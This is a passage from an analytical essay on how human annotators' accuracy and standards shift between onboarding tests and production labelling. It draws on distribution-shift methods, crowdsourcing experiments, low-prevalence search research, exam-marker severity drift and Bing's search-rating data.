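Machine-learning researchers study this problem with a model in place of the annotator. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the probability of each output for a given input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. If $x$ is the item and $y$ records whether the annotator labelled it correctly, task shift is a covariate shift.

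Concept shift is a change in $p(y|x)$. González and colleagues give the example of moving the threshold above which something counts as positive. Annotator drift fits this description, since an annotator who becomes stricter has moved their own threshold. A rewrite of the guidelines also fits, since it changes the correct labels. The term therefore doesn't distinguish a change in the annotator from a change in the correct labels.

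In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, but items with the same right answer look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January the model finds it in 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but many more people now have it, so an ambiguous image is more likely to show pneumonia.

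Label shift can harm a dataset without affecting the annotator's accuracy. Suppose an annotator flags unsafe answers and is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe ones. In a calibration set where half the answers are unsafe, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 2% of production answers are unsafe, the annotator is still right 90% of the time, but only about 16% of the flags are correct. Safe answers are so common in production that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the unsafe ones. Simple choices between two answers are less exposed to this problem, because the developer can balance the labels by randomising which answer appears on the left.

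González and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift" and list seven other names for it, including "distribution drift". So the word "drift" in a paper doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's judgment has changed.

### Correcting the score for a new mix

If task shift were the only problem, a manager could correct the onboarding score without testing anyone again. The standard method, which Kimura and Hino survey, is importance weighting. It multiplies each result by the ratio of the item type's share in production to its share in the calibration set:

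$$\sum_x w_c(x)\,\frac{w_t(x)}{w_c(x)}\,a_0(x) = \sum_x w_t(x)\,a_0(x)$$

In the worked example, easy items get a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and hard items get 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. In a test with 80 easy and 20 hard items, the annotator would get 76 and 13 right. The weighted total is 76 × 0.375 + 13 × 3.5, or 74 out of 100, as expected. The manager needs to know the mix of easy and hard items in production but not their right answers.

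The correction is costly on a short test, because a few hard items have to stand for most of the work. Of 20 items, only four would be hard, and each mistake on one of them would lower the corrected score by 17.5 points. A mistake on an easy item would lower it by about 2. *proxymate* (2026), on diagnosing and adjusting proxy estimates, uses a measure called Kish's effective sample size to show how much information remains after weighting:

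$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on item $i$. For the 20-item test, the formula gives 400/51.25, or about 8, so the corrected score is roughly as informative as a test of eight equally weighted items. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) rises from about 6 points to about 17. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns of the same problem in training models, where one heavily weighted example can dominate the result.

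Softer weights give steadier results but bring back some of the original error. Kimura and Hino describe one way to soften them, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would put the annotator's corrected score at about 0.82, between the uncorrected 0.89 and the true 0.74.

Weighting cannot correct for item types that are missing from the calibration set, because their share there is zero and the ratio is undefined. If a fifth of production items are medical questions and the calibration set has none, there are no medical results to weight up. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove more generally that if some inputs occur only in the new setting, an average over that setting based on the old probabilities is arbitrary, because the old data don't determine what value to use for those inputs.

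A manager can still work out limits on the annotator's overall accuracy. If the annotator is right on 74% of non-medical pairs and does no worse than guessing on medical ones, overall accuracy must be between 69% and 79%. Chen and Xia narrow such limits for models by matching each new input with nearby old ones, assuming that a model's output changes gradually between similar inputs. That assumption may be reasonable for two essays on neighbouring topics, but it is riskier when a question that looks like general knowledge depends on how two drugs interact.

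Weighting also cannot correct for drift, because every weighted result still comes from the day of the test. With perfect weights, the score in the example is 0.74, while true accuracy is 0.696. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) examined the general problem in simulations of a proxy, a convenient measure that stands in for one that is harder to get. When only the mix of inputs had changed, confidence intervals calculated with exactly correct weights contained the true value about as often as they should. A bias remained, whatever the weights, when the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed too. Larger samples made the estimate look more precise but didn't remove the bias.

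Their remedy uses past cases in which both the proxy and the true value are known. It subtracts the proxy's average error in those cases and widens the interval to reflect how much the error varied. They tested it on comments from 25 online publications, where the proxy was a model's estimate of how common toxic comments were. At the 95% level, the proxy's intervals overlapped with those based on human labels in 64% of cases before the adjustment and 96% afterwards, but the adjustment made the proxy's intervals more than twice as wide.

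A labelling company could do something similar if it kept onboarding scores and later audit results from earlier projects. It would then know how far onboarding scores usually differ from audit results, but not whether a particular annotator had drifted. The method also fails if a new project differs from the onboarding test in a way that no earlier project did.

### Luck at the pass mark

So far we have treated the onboarding score as the annotator's true accuracy on the calibration mix, but a real test only estimates that accuracy from a limited number of items. If the answers are independent, an annotator with a true accuracy of 75% has about a 22.5% chance of getting at least 17 out of 20 right, enough to pass a test meant for people who are right 85% of the time. With three attempts on fresh items, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 53%. On a 100-item test with a pass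 mark of 85, the same annotator would have only about a 1% chance of passing in a single attempt.

Some projects use even shorter tests. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, set one test of ten images with a pass mark of eight, and another of seven images with a pass mark of five. Someone with a true accuracy of 0.75 would pass the first about 53% of the time and the second about 76% of the time.

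Because of this selection, the scores of annotators who pass overstate their accuracy on average. Annotators with a true accuracy of 75% need luck to pass the 20-item test, and those who pass score about 88% on average. On a second test of the same kind, they would average 75%. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even if neither the annotators nor the items change.

The effect is smaller in a mixed pool, but still large enough to mislead. Suppose half the candidates have a true accuracy of 75% and the other half 90%. About 23% of the weaker half and 87% of the stronger half pass, so roughly one in five of those admitted is from the weaker half. Those who pass average 91% on the entry test, but would average about 87% if retested immediately. This 4-point fall is nearly as large as the drift in the worked example. Anyone who uses entry scores as the baseline for a control chart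 (a plot of quality over time with limits for normal variation) is therefore likely to see a decline that never happened. Measuring accuracy again after selection would give a better baseline.

### Does the test measure diligence?

The best objection to this argument is that an entry test may measure how careful someone is in general, as well as their skill on the test items. Someone who reads the instructions, checks facts and doesn't just click through may do the same on any kind of task. Morinaga and colleagues suggested this after an experiment with cattle images, in which people who passed the harder test also did better on the easier task. If so, a test could be useful even if its items didn't resemble the work.

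This objection is to the premise that annotators have different strengths. If one trait determines how annotators compare on every type of item, A cannot beat B on easy items and lose to B on hard ones, so whoever is best on the calibration mix is best on any mix. In its stronger form, the objection is also that diligence is stable, so accuracy on a given type barely changes over time and the drift term is close to zero.

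Even the strong form of the diligence argument doesn't solve the problem of task shift. A diligent annotator can be right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, and their overall accuracy will still fall from 89% to 74% when the share of hard items rises enough. The argument could therefore justify using the test to choose between candidates, but not using the score to estimate how many production labels are correct. If careful and careless annotators differ mainly on hard items, as they appear to in the Microsoft data, a harder test would separate them better.

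Some evidence suggests that workers' quality is stable over time. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), crowd workers who completed at least 100 image descriptions started at 97.9% accuracy on average and ended at 96.6%. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, cites a finding, apparently from the same research, that a worker's first five tasks can predict their long-term quality. These results suggest that drift is small for simple tasks. They do not show whether a score on one kind of item predicts quality on another, because the five tasks were part of the work itself.

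Other successes are harder to interpret. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) reports that 346 people took an entry test for marking disease names in medical abstracts, and 145 passed and completed at least one abstract. The project later blocked only one of them for repeatedly doing badly on hidden test questions. The entry test may have kept out most people who would have failed those checks, or there may have been few such people to begin with. We can't tell which, because those who failed the test never did the work.

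A test may also be a poor guide to how carefully annotators work afterwards. Candidates know that the test decides whether they get the job, so some may take more care over it than over their thousandth comparison. In Taplin and Reid's experiment, reliability fell abruptly when students believed that practice had ended and real data collection had begun.

A project could test whether general diligence or specific skills matter more by giving the same annotators several very different types of item with agreed answers, first at onboarding and again some months later, hidden among their ordinary tasks. If general diligence matters more, an onboarding score on factual questions should predict accuracy on code about as well as it predicts accuracy on further factual questions. If specific skills matter more, the prediction should be clearly weaker for code. Repeating the types would also show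 whether annotators' accuracy on each had changed.

The tests would have to be much longer than usual. Suppose annotators' true accuracies average 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 20-item test adds chance error of about 8 points. Even if one trait determined accuracy on both types of item, scores on two such tests would correlate at only about 0.28 (25/(25 + 64)), and a manager could easily conclude that the skills were unrelated. With 200 items of each type, the correlation would be about 0.80. The project would also need to admit a random selection of the people who failed, because true accuracies are likely to be closer together among those who passed, which would make even a good test seem to predict very little.

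## Experiments in which the test and the work differed

Some researchers have varied the entry test while giving everyone the same work afterwards. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) did this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers labelled results from a retailer's product search. "Matching" meant the product the shopper most likely wanted. An iPhone case was "Not Matching" for the query "iphone", because it was relevant but not the phone. Two other labels, "Off Topic" and "Spam", covered everything else.

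Workers first had to pass 20 training questions with known answers, and earned nothing if they failed. After that, every 20 ordinary questions came with five more with known answers. Workers who got one wrong saw the right answer and an explanation, and the researchers blocked workers with poor accuracy.

The researchers split the workers randomly into five groups and varied how often "Not Matching" was the right answer in each group's training questions, from 8% to 84%. In the work itself, it was the right answer for 82.67% of the results in every group. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 did the training and 116 passed.

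| "Not Matching" share of training questions | Workers who passed | Average individual accuracy | Precision of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 | 0.690 | 0.921 |
| 23.3% | 18 | 0.708 | 0.932 |
| 47.3% | 25 | 0.749 | 0.936 |
| 56% | 37 | 0.763 | 0.932 |
| 84% | 17 | 0.790 | 0.912 |

Precision here is the share of results labelled "Not Matching" that really were.

Individual accuracy rose steadily as the training questions became more like the work, which supports using a calibration set with the same mix as production. But a worker who answered "Not Matching" every time would have been right on 82.67% of the results, which is better than the average worker in any group. That worker would also have missed every matching product, so accuracy is a poor guide when one answer is this common.

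The researchers collected five trusted labels for each result and also scored the majority's choice. On this measure, the group with 47.3% "Not Matching" in its training questions did best, at 87.67%. The group whose training matched the work reached 85%, even though its members were more accurate individually.

Both results can hold because a vote removes errors that workers make separately, but not errors they share. If five people are each right 79% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right on about 93% of items. The matched group's actual vote fell 8 points short of this. For the more even group, the same calculation gives about 90%, and the actual vote fell only 2 points short. Workers in the matched group therefore seem to have been wrong on the same results more often. Le and colleagues suggest that workers notice when one answer is usually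 right and lean towards it. That would lead them to make the same mistakes on doubtful products.

The experiment is less decisive than the table suggests. The published percentages fit a test set of 600 results. If that is the correct size, the gap between the two votes is only 16 results, and the researchers report no significance test. The share of "Off Topic" training questions also varied between groups. Pass rates ranged from 72% to 93%, so the workers who remained after training may have differed between groups. The average for individual accuracy gives each worker equal weight, but prolific workers cast more of the votes.

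Even so, the result complicates the advice to copy the production mix. The accuracy formula in the previous section treats an annotator's accuracy on each type of item as fixed, but here the mix of training questions seems to have changed it. Suppose the longer response is the agreed answer to 84% of the pairs in a calibration set. Annotators who get feedback on those pairs may learn to choose the longer response, and their scores will look good as long as the longer response is usually the better one. A project could avoid this by training annotators with feedback on an even mix, then estimating their accuracy without feedback on a separate set that matches production.

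### Hard tests and easy work

The cattle-image experiment by Morinaga and colleagues varied the difficulty of the test. In the easy task, workers looked at a picture of a cow and said whether they could see a balloon-like membrane near its rear. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another. If none was, they chose among four categories based on how many cows were in view and how much of them was hidden.

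The researchers ran both tasks with four groups of workers: those who had passed the easy test, those who had passed the hard one, those with Amazon's "Masters" certification, and those who had not been screened. Three workers labelled each image, and the final label was decided by a vote that gave better workers more weight. The table gives the accuracy of the final labels, with the number of workers in brackets.

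| | No filter | Masters badge | Passed easy test | Passed hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.913 (194) | 0.944 (24) | 0.932 (26) | 0.964 (16) |
| Hard task | 0.645 (40) | 0.528 (26) | 0.717 (17) | 0.761 (19) |

People who had passed the hard test produced better labels than those who had passed the easy one, on both the easy task and the hard task. The researchers had expected the best labels when the test and the task were the same, which was true only for the hard task. There, the matching test was also the harder one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from matching and how much from difficulty.

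The experiment does provide evidence that a test can be useful for work it doesn't resemble. On the hard task, people who had passed the easy test gave better labels than unfiltered workers, by about 7 percentage points. But the Masters results are hard to reconcile with the diligence explanation that Morinaga and colleagues proposed. Masters did better on the easy task than people who had passed the easy test, yet came last on the hard one, below people with no qualification. If the Masters qualification reflects general carefulness, then carefulness wasn't enough to do well on the hard task. But the qualification may not reflect carefulness, since Amazon publishes no clear criteria for awarding it.

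The groups were small for drawing conclusions about people. On the easy task, 16 workers supplied about 6,000 labels, an average of 375 each, so one very good or very careless worker could have noticeably changed the group's result. The researchers report statistically significant differences (p < 0.01) using a chi-square test, but such a test normally treats every label as independent, which exaggerates the evidence when so few people produced the labels. The design also leaves open whether the hard test selected better workers or just put off those unwilling to make an effort. The distinction might not matter to a manager, but the second effect could disappear if the pay were good enough for people to put up with a hard test.

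### When one answer becomes rare

In both experiments, the work stayed the same once people had started it. In production, the mix of items often keeps changing. For example, as a model becomes safer, annotators who check its answers for harm will see fewer harmful ones. Experiments on other tasks suggest that this decline can change how people judge the remaining items.

Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, had six groups of 20 workers judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. Each worker saw 30 documents. For three of the groups, only three of the 30 were relevant, and these came first, last, or mixed in with the rest. When they came last, workers marked many of the earlier, irrelevant documents as relevant. Precision was lowest in that group and highest in the group that saw the relevant documents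 first. For the groups with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, order made no significant difference.

The evidence is thin, and Qarout and colleagues called it preliminary. They used a single topic, and the difference in precision barely passed their threshold (p = 0.007, against a cutoff of 0.008). Accuracy and recall (the share of relevant documents that workers found) followed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Workers who saw no relevant document for a long time may never have learned what one looked like, which would be a failure of training rather than a change in standard.

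A better-known set of experiments can separate the two, because everyone began with plenty of examples. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at half for the other. By the end, the students who saw few blue dots were calling shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's judgments hardly changed.

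The effect persisted when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer, when the change came all at once, and when they asked students to be consistent. They also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. By the coefficients in their statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no instruction. When blue dots became more common instead, the concept of blue narrowed.

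The final experiment is the closest to safety labelling. The researchers gave 84 students 240 short research proposals and asked them to act as an ethics board, approving or rejecting each one. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. Each proposal's "objective" ethicality was its average rating from a separate group of online workers. These ratings make the change in standard measurable, but don't show that the stricter decisions were wrong.

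Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reproduced the effect with blue dots when participants got no feedback. But when the computer told people after every dot whether they were right, the effect reversed, and they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. The researchers found the same reversal with rounded and bumpy shapes, but people who had first done that task with feedback did not widen the category when they repeated it without feedback. One of the original researchers took part in this study, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

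### Missing what rarely appears

The reversed effect was already known from research on airport screening and radiology. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) later reported that participants in that study missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

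Fleck and Mitroff repeated the search with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to correct their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in a group of ten. Before corrections, they had missed 27% of the rare tools, so they often realised that they had seen one just after pressing the wrong key. Such mistakes look like poor judgment in the data, but a project could fix some of them by letting annotators go back and change their answers.

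Psychologists use two measures to distinguish a loss of ability from a change in willingness to report something. Let $H$ be the share of targets that people report and $F$ the share of target-free displays in which they wrongly report one. The function $z$ converts a share into its position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. Sensitivity, $d'$, and criterion, $c$, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

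A higher criterion means that people need more evidence before they report a target. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, $H$ was 0.90 and $F$ was 0.007 when half of the displays contained a tool, so sensitivity was about 3.74 and the criterion was 0.59. When tools were rare, $H$ fell to 0.69 and $F$ to 0.0006. Sensitivity was still about 3.74, but the criterion rose to 1.37, which means people could tell tools from other objects as well as before but were much less inclined to report one. The pattern is clear, although these figures come from group averages and false reports were so rare that a few more would change them.

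Other experiments mostly agree. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people got feedback after every decision. The true average may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

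Some studies are exceptions. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Hip fracture or not* reports that experts became less likely to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more likely to. The evidence for that difference was modest (p = 0.04).

Some kinds of target can also be much rarer than the overall target rate suggests. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder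 to recognise, so this comparison isolates the effect of rarity less well than an experiment that changes only how often the same item appears.

### What rarity could do to safety labels

In the earlier safety-labelling example, unsafe answers made up half of the calibration set but only 2% of production. The example assumed that annotators were equally accurate in both, but these experiments suggest two ways their judgments could change.

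Annotators who get no feedback may begin to flag more borderline answers. Suppose 1,000 answers include 20 that are harmful and 180 that touch on a sensitive subject but are acceptable. An annotator who flags all the harmful answers and 10% of the borderline ones flags 38 answers, 18 of them wrongly. If the annotator's idea of harm widens to include 25% of the borderline answers, the total rises to 65, with 45 flagged wrongly. A manager could conclude that the model had become less safe, and training on these labels would teach it to avoid harmless questions.

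If annotators instead become more reluctant to flag answers, they might catch 14 of the 20 harmful answers and flag only 5% of the borderline ones. With only 23 flags in total, the model will seem safer even though its answers haven't changed. Misses are also harder to discover than false flags, because reviewing only flagged answers will never reveal them.

I expect the widening to be more likely when annotators judge short answers one at a time, because the ethics-board experiment had a similar form and safety annotators seldom learn immediately whether they were right. Judging a long answer is more like a visual search, since a bored annotator can overlook one dangerous step among forty harmless lines of code. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches with common or rare targets and attributed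 most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Both predictions are uncertain, however. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback prevented the extra caution but didn't make people more inclined to report targets. In all of these tasks, people also judged one item or scene at a time, so the results are more relevant to safety flags and ratings than to choices between two answers, where an annotator can compare a harmful answer with a safe one.

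Results are mixed on whether feedback on a few known cases holds the standard steady. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce misses. The only one that worked was inserting short runs in which targets were common, with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports better detection when known cases with feedback were spread through the work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted cases didn't raise sensitivity above what a second screener achieved. A project that adds known harmful answers should therefore track harmless answers wrongly flagged as well as misses.

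### When people know that someone is checking

Annotators may also take more care over an onboarding check because they know it is a test. In the 1970s, research on observer drift examined this directly.

*Reliability Assessment of Observation Data* (Reid, 1970) compared observers' agreement with a standard when they knew they were being checked and when they believed they were not. Agreement fell sharply once they thought the checks had stopped. *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) compared open checks with hidden ones and again found higher agreement in the open ones. Observers also adjusted their coding towards the habits of whichever assessor they knew was checking them.

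Annotators adjusting to their reviewers is more troubling for preference labels than annotators making less effort. An annotator who takes less care when unobserved will probably produce noisier labels, which repeated labelling can reveal. But an annotator who has learned that one reviewer likes short answers and another likes caveats can satisfy each of them when that reviewer is checking, then use a third standard for everything else. Both reviewers would report good agreement without learning much about the production labels.

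Hidden checks avoid this only while annotators can't recognise them, and the benchmark texts in OpenAI's 2019 project eventually became recognisable. Le and colleagues' workers also found out that a question had been a check whenever they got it wrong. Such feedback involves a trade-off, because it helps people learn a standard but also shows them which questions are checks.

Being watched may affect behavioural observers more than it affects annotators. Observers often have to code events as they happen, with no chance to look again, so a small lapse in attention lowers agreement. An annotator can reread two answers before choosing. But annotators who are paid a fixed amount per task earn less per hour if they reread, which gives them a reason to hurry whenever they think nobody will notice.

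### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments were short. Fleck and Mitroff's participants searched for about 80 minutes, Qarout and colleagues' workers judged 30 documents each, and Levari and colleagues' students made between 240 and 1,000 decisions. An effect that appears within an hour could grow over three months of full-time work, or annotators could learn to correct for it. We can't tell which from these experiments, and an effect that takes weeks to develop would not have appeared in them.

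Most of the experiments also asked questions with defensible correct answers, such as whether a picture contains a tool. The correct answer is much less certain when annotators compare two fluent chatbot responses that differ in tone. Their standards may shift more easily in such comparisons because they have less to check their judgments against, but the same uncertainty would make the shift harder to measure. None of the experiments followed people through a long project of comparing chatbot responses, so the size of these effects on preference labels is still unknown.

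## How raters changed in examinations, search evaluation and crowd work

People who mark exams, rate search results or label images may do the same work for weeks or years, far longer than the participants in those experiments. Records of their work can show how far and in which direction their judgments moved. The cause is harder to identify, because the items, the workload and the people often changed at the same time.

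### Measuring a marker's severity

A marker's average score can fall from one week to the next because the marker has become harsher or because the essays have got weaker. Examination researchers try to separate the two with statistical models that estimate the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together. One of these is the many-facet Rasch model, which *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends to markers whose severity changes. For a mark of pass or fail, its basic form is

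$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta - \alpha$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a pass, $\theta$ the candidate's ability, $\delta$ the difficulty of the task and $\alpha$ the marker's severity. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a pass, measured in units called logits. On a scale with more than two grades, the model has a similar equation for each step from one grade to the next.

To allow for drift, researchers add a term for each marker in each period, so that severity becomes $\alpha + \gamma_t$, where $\gamma_t$ is the change since the first period. Suppose a candidate's ability is 1, the task's difficulty is 0.5 and the marker's severity is 0. The log-odds of passing are then 0.5, or a 62% chance. If the marker's severity rises by 0.5, the log-odds fall to 0 and the chance to 50%. For a much stronger candidate, with an ability of 3.5, the same change lowers the chance only from 95%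 to 92%. A calibration set of clear cases would therefore barely show a change that has a large effect on borderline ones.

Severity has a different effect when an annotator chooses between two answers. A harsher annotator would give both answers lower marks, and subtracting one log-odds from the other leaves only the difference in quality:

$$(\theta_A - \delta - \alpha) - (\theta_B - \delta - \alpha) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

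Severity drift can therefore directly distort ratings and safety flags, but it does not affect a choice between two answers if the annotator is equally harsh on both. A growing dislike of long answers would bias that choice, because it lowers the longer answer's mark more than the shorter one's.

The model also cannot show whether every marker became harsher by 0.5 logits while every candidate improved by 0.5 logits, because all the probabilities would stay the same. Researchers need outside information to tell these changes apart, such as work that they know has not changed.

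In *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching*, observers rated apprentice teachers six times over a school year. The model's term for time fell from 1.57 to −1.35 logits as ratings rose. A shift of that size would, for example, raise an apprentice's chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring ratings from 19% to 81%. The researchers give three possible explanations: the apprentices taught better, they had learned what the observers were looking for, or the observers had changed as they came to know the framework and the apprentices. The ratings alone can't show how much each contributed.

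Recorded performances can show whether examiners' scoring has changed, because the performance itself stays the same. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* examined clinical exams in which examiners scored some performances on video as well as live students. The same videos received scores 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when examiners saw them late in the sequence rather than early. The effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it must have come from the examiners. The exams' overall scores showed no significant linear trend, so an organiser who looked only at those might have concluded that nothing had changed. The direction may not generalise, since earlier studies had found that scores could rise or fall over an exam.

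### Harsher, less accurate or more cautious

A marker's scoring can change while their average score stays the same. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* measures accuracy by the size of a marker's errors, ignoring whether each is too high or too low. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe a third fault, centrality, in which markers bunch their scores around the middle of the scale more than the performances warrant. The table shows how three markers might score five essays whose agreed scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

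| Marker | Scores given | Average | Average error | Correlation with agreed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Avoids extremes | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Mixes up the order | 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The harsher marker has the largest average error, but adding a point to each score would correct them all. No similar adjustment would correct the scores of the marker who avoids extremes, because that marker gave three different essays the same score. The third marker's scores have the right average and spread, so the mistakes can be found only by comparing them with the agreed scores. Tracking average scores would identify only the harsher marker.

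All three problems can arise after a marker has started work. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature and found that some markers' accuracy changed significantly as the marking went on, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) also analysed severity drift and central tendency as separate effects.

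Jin and Eckes count a narrower spread of ratings as centrality only if the variation in the work being rated doesn't explain it. This distinction helps in interpreting the Llama 2 labels, where annotators marked more and more pairs as "negligibly better". The annotators may have become more cautious, but the answers may also have become more alike, in which case a narrower spread was correct.

Some changes are much easier to detect than others. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested their method on simulated markers with known faults. It was useful for finding markers who came to favour the middle or the extremes of the scale, particularly when the change was moderate or large. It was worse at finding the effects of practice and fatigue, which it detected more than half the time only when they were very large. A study using such a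 method could therefore find no fatigue even if the markers had tired.

### From one examination to the next

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) used one measure of severity and two of consistency to test whether a large group of markers rated the writing paper of a national English exam in the same way between 2002 and 2014. Individual markers' characteristics were not stable, and the study concluded that predicting them from one exam to the next was difficult, although not impossible.

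The effect on candidates may still be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics marking was fairly stable across successive exams, while markers of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay markers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' final scores by less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

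Measurement Incorporated sells test-scoring services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the two findings are compatible. A final score usually combines several traits and questions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. A developer who trains on ratings of separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone, would lose some of this protection. If annotators became stricter about tone and more lenient about accuracy, the overall average might stay level while both sets of ratings changed.

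Some trained raters seem to have changed very little. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed practitioners who used CAFAS, a set of scales for how well young people cope at school, at home and elsewhere. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with the reference scores when they qualified, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. On the behaviour scale, the correlation fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after one year but recovered to 0.945.

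This is good evidence that they could still rank cases correctly. It is weaker evidence that their severity hadn't changed, because the correlation would be just as high if every practitioner had become harsher by the same amount on every case, as the first marker in the table did. The later figures also came from recertification exercises, which the practitioners presumably knew were tests, and observers in the 1970s experiments were more reliable when they knew they were being checked. Only 193 of the original 315 practitioners had a valid three-year result, and those who dropped out may have been less reliable.

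### Ratings of search results at Bing

Bing relies on human judges to rate how well its search results answer a query. In April 2021, one of its daily quality measures fell by nearly 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, almost overnight. The measure normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022, *The Crowd is Made of People*). Each daily figure was based on tens of thousands of labels, so a few careless judges were unlikely to have caused the drop.

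The team traced the fall in scores to labels from a few days, especially those from judges in a small number of countries. The judging system and workload had not changed, and the team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain such a large fall. When the team collected new labels, the scores returned to normal. This is strong evidence that the labelling had changed rather than the quality of the search results.

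A major religious festival had started when the scores fell, and most of the countries with the biggest changes had large populations observing it, so judges may have been tired or hungry. Thomas and colleagues call this theory plausible but say they will never know the cause, because they could not interview the judges. The festival might also have changed who was working, in which case some of the fall would be due to a different workforce rather than annotator drift. Collecting new labels can show that something went wrong with the old ones, but cannot distinguish between these explanations.

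Thomas and colleagues then looked for patterns in several hundred thousand other labels, which rated web pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test, and auditors continued to check their work. Bing paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Their ratings still varied with the circumstances in which they worked.

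| Circumstance | Difference in score (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 |
| Each further hour in a session | +1.09 |
| Each further page from the same website | +0.5 |

Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest from the morning to the early afternoon. The pattern remained when the statistical model allowed for differences between judges, so harsher judges working at night don't fully explain it. Versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges rated the old version before dawn and the new one in the early afternoon, the time of day alone could make the new one look better.

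The weekday pattern depended on the country. American judges, for example, gave sharply higher ratings at weekends, while judges in Spain gave very low ones on Mondays. A project that tested its annotators on a Monday would have measured a slightly different standard from the one reflected in labels pooled from the whole week, and the size of the difference would have varied by region.

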